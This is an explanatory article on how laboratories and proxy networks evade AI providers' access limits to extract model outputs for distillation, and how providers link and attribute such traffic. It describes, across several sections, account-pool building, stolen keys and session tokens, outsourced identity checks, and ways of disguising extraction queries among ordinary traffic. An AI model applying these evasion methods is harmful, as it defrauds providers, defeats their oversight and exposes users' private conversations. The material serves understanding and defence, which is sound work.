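# Evading AI providers' access limits with many accounts and disguised queries, and how providers attribute it

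## What providers restrict and why one user may need many accounts

AI providers, the companies that run large AI models and sell or give access to them, limit who may use the models, from where, how much and for what. Some organisations get round these limits by spreading their requests over many accounts, sending them through intermediaries and wording them like everyday work. In the best-known cases, they do this to collect a model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them. Providers can respond by searching their records for such traffic, working out which accounts one party controls, and trying to identify that party. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of gathering more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

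### How providers sell access

Someone who opens Claude or ChatGPT in a browser or an app uses a personal account, either free or with a fixed-price subscription. Developers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the provider's servers and receive the model's reply. Each request carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to bill. Providers usually charge by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes or generates.

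Users can also reach a model indirectly, through cloud companies that offer other firms' models, authorised resellers, or software products with a model built in. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to all of these routes, including to the end users of other companies' products built on Claude. The current text took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

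The contract a user accepts depends on how they get access. Individuals who use Claude accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which prohibit automated access, such as by a script, except through an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it. Businesses and API customers accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* instead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise has *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals and a separate Services Agreement for businesses and developers.

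### Limits on volume, place and ownership

Providers restrict how much a customer may use a model, what the customer may do with it, and which parts of its output the customer can see. They also restrict access based on where the customer is and who owns it.

Volume is the simplest reason one user may need many accounts. In the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement, OpenAI defined usage limits as caps on users, messages, tokens or the rate of throughput, and it forbade customers from configuring the service to avoid them. If a provider allows each account 1,000 requests a day, a developer who wants a million answers needs 1,000 days with one account but only two with 500. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted seem to have been divided in a similar way. They average roughly 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, a number that a busy programmer could plausibly reach alone.

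Geographic limits start from a list of supported countries. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API but publishes no separate list of excluded ones. In mid-2026, mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea were not on the list. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend an account for using its services from an unsupported country or for offering them to others there. It also blocks customers whose payment method comes from a country not on the list. A legitimate customer may lose access while travelling and may keep seeing the error on the same device after returning home. The checks therefore apply to the connection, device and means of payment, not to the customer's nationality or employer.

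Anthropic goes further and restricts access by ownership. Its terms already excluded China, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic therefore barred any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever that entity operates. It argued that the law in those regions can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to advance their parents' own AI development. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

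OpenAI's May 2025 agreement restricted customers by location but, unlike Anthropic's rule, not by ownership. ConductAtlas records that a new version replaced it on 1 January 2026. Sanctions lists aside, a Singapore company wholly owned by a Beijing firm would satisfy a location rule but not Anthropic's ownership rule. Its requests come from a Singapore network address and its invoices go to a Singapore office, so neither reveals the owner. Anthropic can enforce the ownership rule only if it finds out who the customer is, and a customer who expects to be refused has a reason to use other names.

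### Distillation and the limits on use

Providers forbid many uses, from fraud to weapons design. In most of the large evasion cases, the forbidden use was distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher").

A small company that wants a cheap model for shop arithmetic can train one on a large model's replies. For example, it asks the large model what a coat cost before a 20 per cent discount if it now costs $40. The large model replies that $40 is 80 per cent of the old price, so the coat cost 40 / 0.8 = $50. The company saves the question and reply as a pair, collects tens of thousands more, and trains the small model on them. Training adjusts the small model's internal numbers to make each token of the large model's replies more probable. For a question *x* and a reply made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it lowers −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁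 … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability that the small model assigns. The small model learns the method as well as the answers, even though nobody has written out the rules of percentages for it.

Distillation is legitimate in itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. A laboratory that owns the teacher model can do this better than an outsider because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, while an outsider usually sees only the finished text. Distilling another company's model without its agreement breaches a contract. An extraction campaign is an organised, unauthorised effort to collect a model's outputs in bulk, usually for distillation.

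Anthropic's documents differ on which training counts as unauthorised. Its Usage Policy forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorisation. The help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's own, such as sentiment classifiers and summarisation tools, but not general-purpose chatbots. The same page also lists "using Outputs as training targets for models" as a prohibited use. Read literally, that would rule out most of the classifiers the page allows. The clause of the Commercial Terms that ConductAtlas reproduces concerns competing products and competing models.

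OpenAI forbids individual users from developing models that compete with it. Its May 2025 business agreement had the same rule with two exceptions. Customers could train models that classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models, and they could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its own service. Both companies assign ownership of the outputs to the customer, so the restriction on training is a contractual promise by the customer and does not depend on the provider owning the text.

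Anthropic gives two reasons for its restriction. The first is that a student model does not inherit the teacher's safety measures, and Anthropic cannot see how people deploy it. The second is that Anthropic does not want to help anyone build a direct competitor. The safety reason would apply to any carelessly built student model, so the exemption for non-competing models fits the commercial reason better. Safety could still explain part of the exemption, because a sentiment classifier is much less dangerous than a chatbot.

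Providers limit what customers can see because outputs are valuable for training. If the large model had answered the question about the coat with only "$50", the student would have had much less to learn from. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer. Rivals would most like to have this text, called the reasoning trace, so providers often hide it or show a summary. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic explains that Claude summarises its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training, and that the API returns a reference to the raw reasoning instead of the text itself.

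Extra accounts can get an operator past a cap on volume but not past this limit, because the provider withholds the hidden text from every account. They still help an operator who tries to extract the text, because the provider will ban some of the accounts used in the attempt.

### Why limits fall on accounts

When a provider's server receives a request, it uses the attached key or login to look up the account, checks the request against that account's allowance and permissions, and replies or refuses. The account is a record with an email address, a payment method and a history of use. The provider knows whoever is behind it only through what they entered at sign-up and the traces their requests leave.

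Providers use their contracts to tie each account to one person. OpenAI and Anthropic both require accurate registration details and forbid individual users from sharing their accounts. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement also limited each end-user account to one user and banned the sale or transfer of API keys. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids creating several accounts to avoid detection, using a different account to return after a ban, and reselling access without permission.

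Having more than one account is not in itself suspicious. A person may keep one for work and one for home, and under the May 2025 agreement OpenAI set up a separate workspace for any subsidiary that wanted to buy on its own. One account may also serve many users. A company's API key can legitimately carry questions from everyone who uses its app, but some accounts are shared improperly. Anthropic traced a grant application for poxvirus research to a single account and found that the account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The number of accounts can therefore be higher or lower than the number of people or firms behind them.

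An operator (whoever runs the accounts) can exploit the gap with an account pool, a set of accounts that it controls and uses interchangeably. The pool multiplies the volume cap, keeps working if any one account is lost, and leaves each account with a short, unremarkable history.

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, describes the general form of this problem. Its name comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The paper concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers cooperate without a central owner and keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or cheats. This protection is lost if all the copies are on one machine that uses several names. Douceur distinguished the entity, which is the actual party, from the identity, which is the name it presents to others. He asked whether participants who see only messages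 can make sure that each identity belongs to a different entity.

Participants can test each identity's resources, for instance by requiring it to solve a puzzle that takes a whole computer to finish in time. Douceur showed that this limits the number of false identities but does not prevent them. A cheat with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the test must admit can present ρ identities (rounded down), so one with fifty times the computing power can present fifty. The participants must also test all identities at the same moment. Otherwise the cheat can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and present any number of identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not help much either, because a group of cheats large enough to supply the required number of vouchers can admit as many false identities as it likes. Douceur concluded that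 without a trusted central authority to certify identities, one party can always present many, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

An AI provider is in a better position than a peer-to-peer network because it decides centrally who gets an account, so the theorem does not imply that it must fail. But issuing accounts centrally is not the same as verifying identities. Ordinary sign-up confirms only that an applicant controls an email address and perhaps a phone number or a payment card, and one person can have several of each. Fees, like Douceur's puzzles, deter a hobbyist from opening 5,000 accounts but do little to deter a company with a large training budget. Checks of official documents come closer to real certification, and providers require them from some users. Yet even a genuine passport shows only who opened the account, not who writes the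 requests or who pays for them.

### Three questions about suspicious traffic

An account does not establish who is using a model, so a provider has to infer it, and each part of that inference can be wrong independently of the others. For example, a provider might notice 400 accounts sending programming problems in similar wording and asking for full explanations.

Providers judge whether traffic is extraction mostly by what the requests ask for, how many there are and how repetitive they are. Similar requests could come from a rival laboratory building a training set, a university testing the model on a standard set of problems, or a software company that has given all its customers the same template. Even a provider that is confident the requests are automated may not know how the replies are used.

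Inferring that one party runs several accounts is called linking, and the resulting group is a cluster. A provider can link accounts using only request metadata, meaning data about a request other than its content, such as its time, network address and the software that sent it. A correct cluster may still contain a lot of innocent traffic. A proxy network, a service that relays its customers' requests through a pool of accounts, may carry an extraction campaign alongside thousands of questions from people who simply live in an unsupported country. Counting the whole cluster as extraction would then exaggerate the campaign, perhaps greatly.

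Attribution means naming the person, firm or state behind a cluster of accounts, with a stated degree of confidence. It needs evidence that points to, or at least matches, something outside the provider's own records. Its target can be the operator, who runs the accounts, or the client, the organisation on whose behalf the requests are sent. A laboratory that runs its own pool of accounts is both, while one that rents access from a proxy network is only a client. A laboratory that buys stored conversations from such a network may never have sent the provider a request.

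## Where the accounts come from: proxy networks, resellers and stolen keys

Someone who needs thousands of accounts can open them, steal them or pay to use other people's. Paying is the easiest because a market already exists. Proxy networks sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and similar models to people who cannot buy it directly or want it for less. Chinese developers call such a service a 中转站, or "transfer station". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an open grey market, with community lists that rank the services by price and reliability. Its customers range from university students and hobbyists to companies that build the access into their own products. A laboratory collecting training data can use the same services.

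### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer in Chengdu wants Claude to find a bug in some code. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, so the programmer pays a proxy network through a Chinese payment app and receives a key that works only with that network. The programmer's software sends the code to the network's server outside China. The server picks an account from its pool, attaches that account's key and forwards the request to Anthropic. Claude's reply comes back the same way. Anthropic records the request as coming from the account holder, at the server's IP address.

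The network's operator can read and store the whole exchange, alter the instructions or pass the request to a different model, even when the traffic is encrypted. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects each connection separately, and the network has to decrypt the request before sending it on.

| Party | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
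|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own request, the reply and the bill | Which account and model produced the reply, and who kept a copy |
| Operator of the proxy network | The full text in both directions, the client's payment and network address, and the accounts in the pool | What the client does with the replies |
| Provider | The text that reaches it, the account's registration and payment details, and the server's network address | The client's address, payment and identity, unless the text gives them away |

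Qian found resellers who buy access wholesale from a proxy network and repackage it for individual customers. The network's client is then the reseller, so even the network's operator may not know who wrote a request.

Many intermediaries are legitimate. Aggregators, for example, offer different companies' models through one interface, usually under agreements with the providers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from "shadow APIs", which it defines as services that bypass a provider's regional limits, sell access using their own credentials and do not document where they send requests. This definition excludes aggregators that disclose their routing and software that only forwards a customer's own key.

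### How operators obtain accounts

Few operators do everything themselves. According to Qian, merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, other businesses supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and the proxy network combines what they sell.

The most direct source is registration under false identities, and operators have automated much of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group with links to China that tried to use a public script to register premium accounts and immediately cancel them. The script supposedly handled the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification codes. A second group, which had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts to share the cost. Google concluded that such groups pay for part of their activity by abusing free trials and by "account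 cycling", in which software keeps replacing used accounts with new ones.

Google's two cases involve suspected hackers, not AI laboratories, and in the first, Google reported an attempt but not a success. The cases still show that the means of running a large pool of accounts are publicly available. Much of the software also has honest uses. For example, a company with keys from several providers may well put them behind one internal gateway, which looks a lot like a small proxy network from outside.

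Identity checks make false registration harder. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, who relied here on informal conversations and desk research, agents respond by recruiting people in poorer countries to complete the check in person. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans users' irises, had a similar problem earlier. Dealers obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

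Someone who steals an API key doesn't need to register an account, because the key's owner has already passed the provider's checks. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that proxy networks often run on keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals, as well as on accounts opened with fake or stolen cards. The same report describes extortionists who took a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key works until someone revokes it, and the owner may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

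Thieves can also take over a session that is already logged in. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) explains how malicious software copies session tokens, the small files that keep a user signed in, from a victim's browser. Anyone with a valid token can skip the password and any second check. Okta, which sells login software, examined stolen data posted on a messaging app in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of tokens that still worked. API keys can leak in bulk too. In March 2026 criminals compromised a widely used program that connects companies to several AI providers, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose many API keys.

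Some supply comes from providers' own promotional credits. Qian mentions a $5 credit for new Anthropic API accounts. In July 2026, according to Okta, Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 in credit that they could spend on AI models, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. One reseller told its customers that it added such accounts to its pool, and charged them 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. A second attributed its low prices to startup credits, which are worth up to $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google. Each reseller had fewer than 1,000 users.

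Anthropic said in February 2026 that fraudsters most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and startup offers, and that it had tightened verification for all three. Applicants qualify for each through an affiliation, which is harder to check than a payment card.

Free trials attract cruder attempts. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at one AI video company over about three years, from only 251 network addresses. It did not say how many succeeded. Some sellers also cheat their buyers. One offered Okta's researchers a new account at the same company for $40 and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership after the trial.

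Other accounts are real and fully paid for, and only sharing them breaks the provider's terms. Heavy use costs far less on a fixed-price subscription than through the API. Qian describes operators who divide one $200-a-month plan among several customers, each with an hourly allowance. People also sell their unused allowances. Unprotected customer-service chatbots are another source, according to the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) summary of an investigation by Matt Lenhard. If a shop's chatbot will answer any question, a reseller can send its own customers' questions through the chatbot, and the shop pays for the answers.

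How much each source contributes is unknown. Anthropic's September report presents fraud as the normal basis of the trade. Qian lists bulk registration, discounts and shared plans as comparatively innocent methods, and says the share of accounts bought with stolen cards is difficult to verify. Anthropic should know more about the accounts it bans, because it can see which payments fail or come back as fraudulent, but it has not published a breakdown.

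### Why a ban on one account changes little

In one case that Anthropic described in February 2026, a proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If the accounts were equally busy, banning one would remove less than 0.005 per cent of the network's capacity. The network would send the next request through another account, and the customer would probably notice nothing. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters", after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and cloud platforms that offer Claude. Customers of a cloud platform register with the cloud company, so Anthropic's own records lack some of the evidence about a network.

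Even banning a whole pool of accounts may not stop a determined client. Anthropic says Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, used two main pools. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, registered with disposable email addresses, paid for with virtual cards and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from other laboratories.

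The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to how much traffic it carries. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, used a network of 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. If the whole network shared that work, each account handled only five or six requests a day. An operator with many spare accounts can keep activity on each one low, or it can work faster by using them heavily and buying replacements.

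The division of labour also protects the market, because a ban hurts the network's operator but leaves the account merchants and customers in place. Qian estimates that a replacement network can be running within hours.

Qian also argues that most customers of the proxy networks want a good model at a low price. In Qian's view, Anthropic's February report and a White House memo of April 2026 misread a trade much larger than extraction when they present the proxy accounts as a means of extracting models. Anthropic found extraction traffic mixed with unrelated customers' requests and interpreted the mixing as a way to avoid detection. Qian's explanation is that the unrelated customers were there first and the laboratory was one more buyer.

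Qian's explanation fits an independent commercial network better, since its operator needs paying customers whether or not any laboratory uses it. A laboratory could still choose such a network for the cover it offers. The difference matters a good deal for enforcement, because stopping a few laboratories would end most of the trade if they had built the networks for themselves, but the networks would survive without them if ordinary demand supports the trade.

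### What an account costs and what it earns

An operator whose account is banned must pay to replace it. The best public measurements of part of that cost come from research on fake social media accounts. Many websites text a code to verify a new user's phone number, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of these prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are more expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

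Cheap verifications do not always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, numbers from one large vendor worked 21 per cent of the time, and those from another worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms can often recognise and block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

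The index does not measure the price of AI accounts, and a phone check is only one part of registration. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says a new ChatGPT account no longer needs a phone check, but a user must pass one before creating a first API key. The price of a verification is therefore the minimum an operator would pay for an account with API access.

An operator who resells access makes money on an account if

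*r* × *V* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of obtaining the account, *V* is the value, at official prices, of the tokens it delivers before it runs out or the provider bans it, and *r* is the fraction of the official price that customers pay. Qian gives the usual Chinese price as 1 yuan for tokens with an official price of $1, which makes *r* about 0.14.

A hypothetical operator opens 1,000 accounts, each with a $5 free credit. It pays the American price of $0.26 per verification, and nine attempts in ten succeed. If it has to pay for failed attempts too, each account costs about $0.29, or $290 in total. The accounts hold $5,000 of credit, which customers buy for about $700. The operator earns roughly $410 before paying for email addresses, servers and labour. If the provider bans every account halfway through its credit, sales fall to $350 and nearly all the profit disappears. If only 21 per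 cent of verifications succeed, each account costs $1.24, and the operator loses money even if the provider bans no accounts.

If each of the same 1,000 accounts came with $100 of cloud credit, they would bring in about $14,000. A ban halfway through would still leave $7,000, against a few hundred dollars for the phone numbers. Cloud companies generally require a payment card too, which raises the cost, but the margin could cover a good deal of extra expense. A ban therefore hurts when it comes early and the account is worth little, but hardly matters when one account gives access to a large credit or a generous subscription.

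A laboratory that runs its own pool resells nothing, so it can ignore *r* and compare the cost of an account with the full value of the tokens. In the first version of the example, it would pay $0.29 for $5 worth of answers. The advantage is even greater for a laboratory in an unsupported country, because it cannot buy the answers from the provider at all.

### What the customers get for their money

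Chinese developers describe the transfer station business as "one fish, three meals", meaning three ways to profit from the same customer. An operator can sell access it obtained cheaply, give the customer less than the advertised model, and keep the conversations to sell. Independent researchers can test whether an unofficial service delivers the advertised model by sending the same questions to the service and to the provider, then comparing the replies.

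Zhang and colleagues looked for shadow APIs in scientific papers, whose readers may not have known the services were used. Among papers with public code from two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that called commercial models, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched other projects for the same web addresses and identified 17 services in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where providers restrict access, which supports Qian's description of a broad clientele of mostly ordinary users. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the study was written.

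They then tested eight models at each of three services, 24 combinations in all. Their main test, a "fingerprint", compared the replies to a set of chosen questions with the replies of known models and picked the nearest match. In 11 of the 24 cases, the nearest match was not the advertised model. When the researchers tried the method on services they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, if all three services were honest, the test would produce about one mismatch in 24 cases.

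Individual matches are less certain than the total. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 that the fingerprint test matched to an open model with 9 billion parameters. Yet their scores on a hard mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5's, and a model that small should have done far worse. The services may have mixed several models, or the fingerprint may have picked the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent through Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

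The more recent audit by Wu and colleagues, from November 2026, covers 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The researchers chose questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper ones usually miss. They flagged a service if its accuracy differed clearly from the official one. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price were flagged for at least one model, as were two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues had found no relation between price and lost accuracy. Both samples are small, so price is at most a weak guide to whether a service supplies the real model.

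Passing the test is also weak evidence that a service supplies the model it advertises. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of a cheaper OpenAI model, and their test detected the substitution only 4 per cent of the time. Services also change over time. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag.

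Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the five, and found that the customer paid for the extra tokens. The service may have added long hidden instructions to each request or simply inflated the count. Either way, the listed price can be misleading. A service that charges a fifth of the official price per token but counts five times as many tokens costs as much as the official API.

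Wu and colleagues considered only services with an English-language website that took credit cards or PayPal, so their figures may not hold for Chinese transfer stations. Still, both audits suggest that a laboratory using an unofficial service to copy a model may pay for Claude's answers and train on those of a cheaper model. The audits also complicate the provider's own estimates, because a network can sell many more requests than reach the provider.

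### The trade in logged conversations

The operator of a proxy network can keep everything that passes through its server, and the conversations are worth money. The most valuable come from programmers who use AI agents to write software. These logs can contain the original problem, the relevant code, each step the agent took and the programmer's corrections, and they often show whether the result worked. The operator gets these realistic tasks from paying customers, while a laboratory would have to pay people to produce them.

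Several Chinese developers have said that the discount only serves to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. Qian finds this plausible and argues that the lowest prices, at 5 or 10 per cent of the official rate, depend on that profit, but adds that nobody has verified whether operators collect and sell logs systematically. Promotional credit can also explain the low prices, so the prices alone do not settle the question. In the cost example, an account with $100 of credit brings in $5 even at 5 per cent of the official price, far more than a phone verification costs. An outside test cannot settle the question either, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a service can return perfect replies and store every one of them.

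More direct evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through intermediaries such as third-party apps and routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them. Anthropic adds that operators of proxy networks often record and sell conversations without their customers' knowledge or consent. It does not name the vendors or say how many conversations SenseTime bought. It says SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation work, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

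Most of the methods a provider might use to notice extraction fail when a laboratory buys other people's conversations instead of sending its own questions. The laboratory does not have to disguise the questions, because they come from the everyday work of many people with different problems and habits. The accounts used may also no longer exist by the time the laboratory buys the conversations. The provider can make the text less useful for training, for instance by summarising the model's reasoning, but it cannot tell from a request whether somebody will later sell the reply.

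Anthropic also accuses MiniMax, one of the three companies it named in February, of setting up its own proxy network through a shell company that has no obvious link to MiniMax and does not disclose the relationship. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations for training.

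The choice of models is weak support for that inference. Customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so a reseller that only wanted to make money would also concentrate on the American models they cannot get. The hidden ownership is stronger evidence, although any company that resells Claude against Anthropic's rules has reason to hide its involvement, whatever its purpose. Anthropic has not published the shell company's name or the evidence connecting it to MiniMax. Proof that the service stored its customers' conversations and passed them to MiniMax's training teams would make the case much stronger.

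## How extraction queries are made to resemble ordinary use

A laboratory that collects its own answers, rather than buying stored conversations, has to send every question to the provider, which can check the text as well as the account. Anthropic's disclosures describe four ways operators make these requests look ordinary: spreading them thinly over many accounts, varying the wording of a template, mixing them with requests from unrelated customers, and forwarding questions from real users. A single campaign can combine several of these.

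Operators may spread queries across accounts for reasons other than disguise. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had sent synchronised traffic through the accounts it used. Anthropic took this for "load balancing", the common practice of sharing work so that no one channel is overloaded. Load balancing makes collection faster and more reliable, and also keeps each account's traffic low. Moonshot spread its requests over hundreds of accounts of different types, which reached Claude by different routes. Anthropic found that this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

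### A harmless prompt, many times over

To teach a model a skill such as data analysis, a laboratory needs thousands of analytical questions with full answers, so it makes sense to write the instructions once and reuse them with different data. Anthropic published an approximation of one such prompt, which instructs the model to act as an "expert data analyst" and provide insights grounded in real data, with "complete and transparent reasoning".

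A hospital manager studying waiting times could send the same prompt. Many people begin a prompt by giving the model a role, and a manager who must defend the figures to a board would want to see the reasoning behind them. A laboratory also wants full reasoning, to use for training, so a provider cannot tell from the text which of the two sent the prompt.

According to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. Suppose 300 accounts each send 100 variations. Any one account could belong to a busy analyst, but the 30,000 requests would be ordinary use only if 300 apparently unconnected analysts had written nearly the same instructions.

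Legitimate use can produce repetitive prompts. A company that builds a data-analysis assistant on Claude may put the same instructions before every customer's question, but it would normally send them all through its own business account. Repetition across hundreds of apparently unrelated accounts is harder to explain, although people copying a popular template from a website could produce it on a small scale.

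Rewording the requests defeats a search for identical text, but some resemblance remains because they must still exercise the skill and produce the kind of answer the laboratory wants. In its February campaign, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and the scores can guide the training of another model. A teacher marking essays might make the same request, but not at that volume.

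Some operators hardly vary their requests. Alibaba's system added the same passage to each request, yet Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026. Investigators can easily search for a fixed passage once they know it, but they first have to notice it among other customers' traffic.

Anthropic met the same difficulty in a fraud case that did not involve distillation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, these invented people sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

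### Requests from unrelated customers

The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February carried extraction requests alongside those of unrelated customers. The operator may have mixed them deliberately or simply had many kinds of customer, but either way a reviewer could miss the extraction. If a tenth of an account's requests come from a laboratory, a reviewer who reads ten at random has a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of the laboratory's. Even if the reviewer does see one, it may look like an ordinary customer's request.

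The important requests can be a small part of an account's history. Anthropic found that customers of one relay account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of those customers drafted an entire poxvirus grant application in about an hour.

A provider that discovers such a relay can ban it without sorting the requests, because unauthorised resale already breaks the rules. But to work out how large an extraction campaign was or what the laboratory wanted, the provider must separate the extraction queries from ordinary use.

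Sorting also requires the provider to have kept the text of the requests. Anthropic describes a platform that served life-science researchers in unsupported regions and hid the content of their requests by using a service with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store what customers send. A provider can still screen such requests as they arrive, but it cannot later compare one with thousands of others.

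### Forwarding and replaying users' requests

A company with its own chatbot or API can use its customers' questions as extraction queries. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent some requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and showed customers the replies as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, mostly to Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models. It also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

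Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing much the same to programmers who use its models through coding tools made by other companies, including Anthropic. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's system checked incoming requests for signs of these tools, marked the customers who used them, and relayed the requests of selected customers to Opus. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, but does not say how many were relayed customer requests. It also says that both companies obtained some of the reasoning that Anthropic normally hides.

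*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) distinguishes answering customers with Claude from training on Claude's answers. A model trained on another model's answers can later work without it, while a service that forwards requests needs that model for every reply. Forwarding also distorts comparisons between products. Customers impressed by a forwarded answer credited Kimi with Claude's work, and a researcher testing Kimi through Moonshot's service could have made the same mistake. How much this matters depends on the share of Kimi's traffic that Moonshot forwarded, which Anthropic's figures do not show.

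Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, stored its customers' conversations and coding sessions with its own MiMo models, then replayed them to Claude. It used Claude to turn the sessions into training material by having it rebuild the software environments the developers had been working in, rewrite long conversations as cleaner exchanges, and judge the quality of answers. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi's customers received Claude's replies.

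Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned this from the start. Xiaomi launched its MiMo-V2-Pro model with a free trial, which attracted developers in many countries, and later extended the trial. Most of the replayed traffic reached Claude just as the trial was ending. The timing fits Anthropic's suspicion but is weak evidence of intent. Companies often launch products with free trials, and Xiaomi would have had the most sessions to replay at the end of the trial whether or not it planned to use them.

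Forwarded requests are harder to classify than those written from a template because most of their content is genuine. They come from people with different problems, languages and levels of skill, who make mistakes, paste in unfinished code and ask follow-up questions. When a company forwards them live, they also arrive while those people are working. DeepSeek's traffic probably looked even more normal because some of the customers it chose were using software that Anthropic had designed for Claude.

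A provider that reads such a request correctly sees a programmer who wants to fix a bug. The violation lies in who passed the request on and what happens to the reply, and the text may not reveal either. Replayed sessions may be somewhat easier to recognise, because the user's follow-up questions respond to another model's answers rather than the provider's, but a developer who switches models halfway through a task can produce the same mismatch.

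### What the users exposed

People tell a chatbot things they intend only for the company that runs it. Forwarding exposed this material to Anthropic, which describes some of it in its September report.

One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. Another user, an engineer at a large state-owned enterprise, revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

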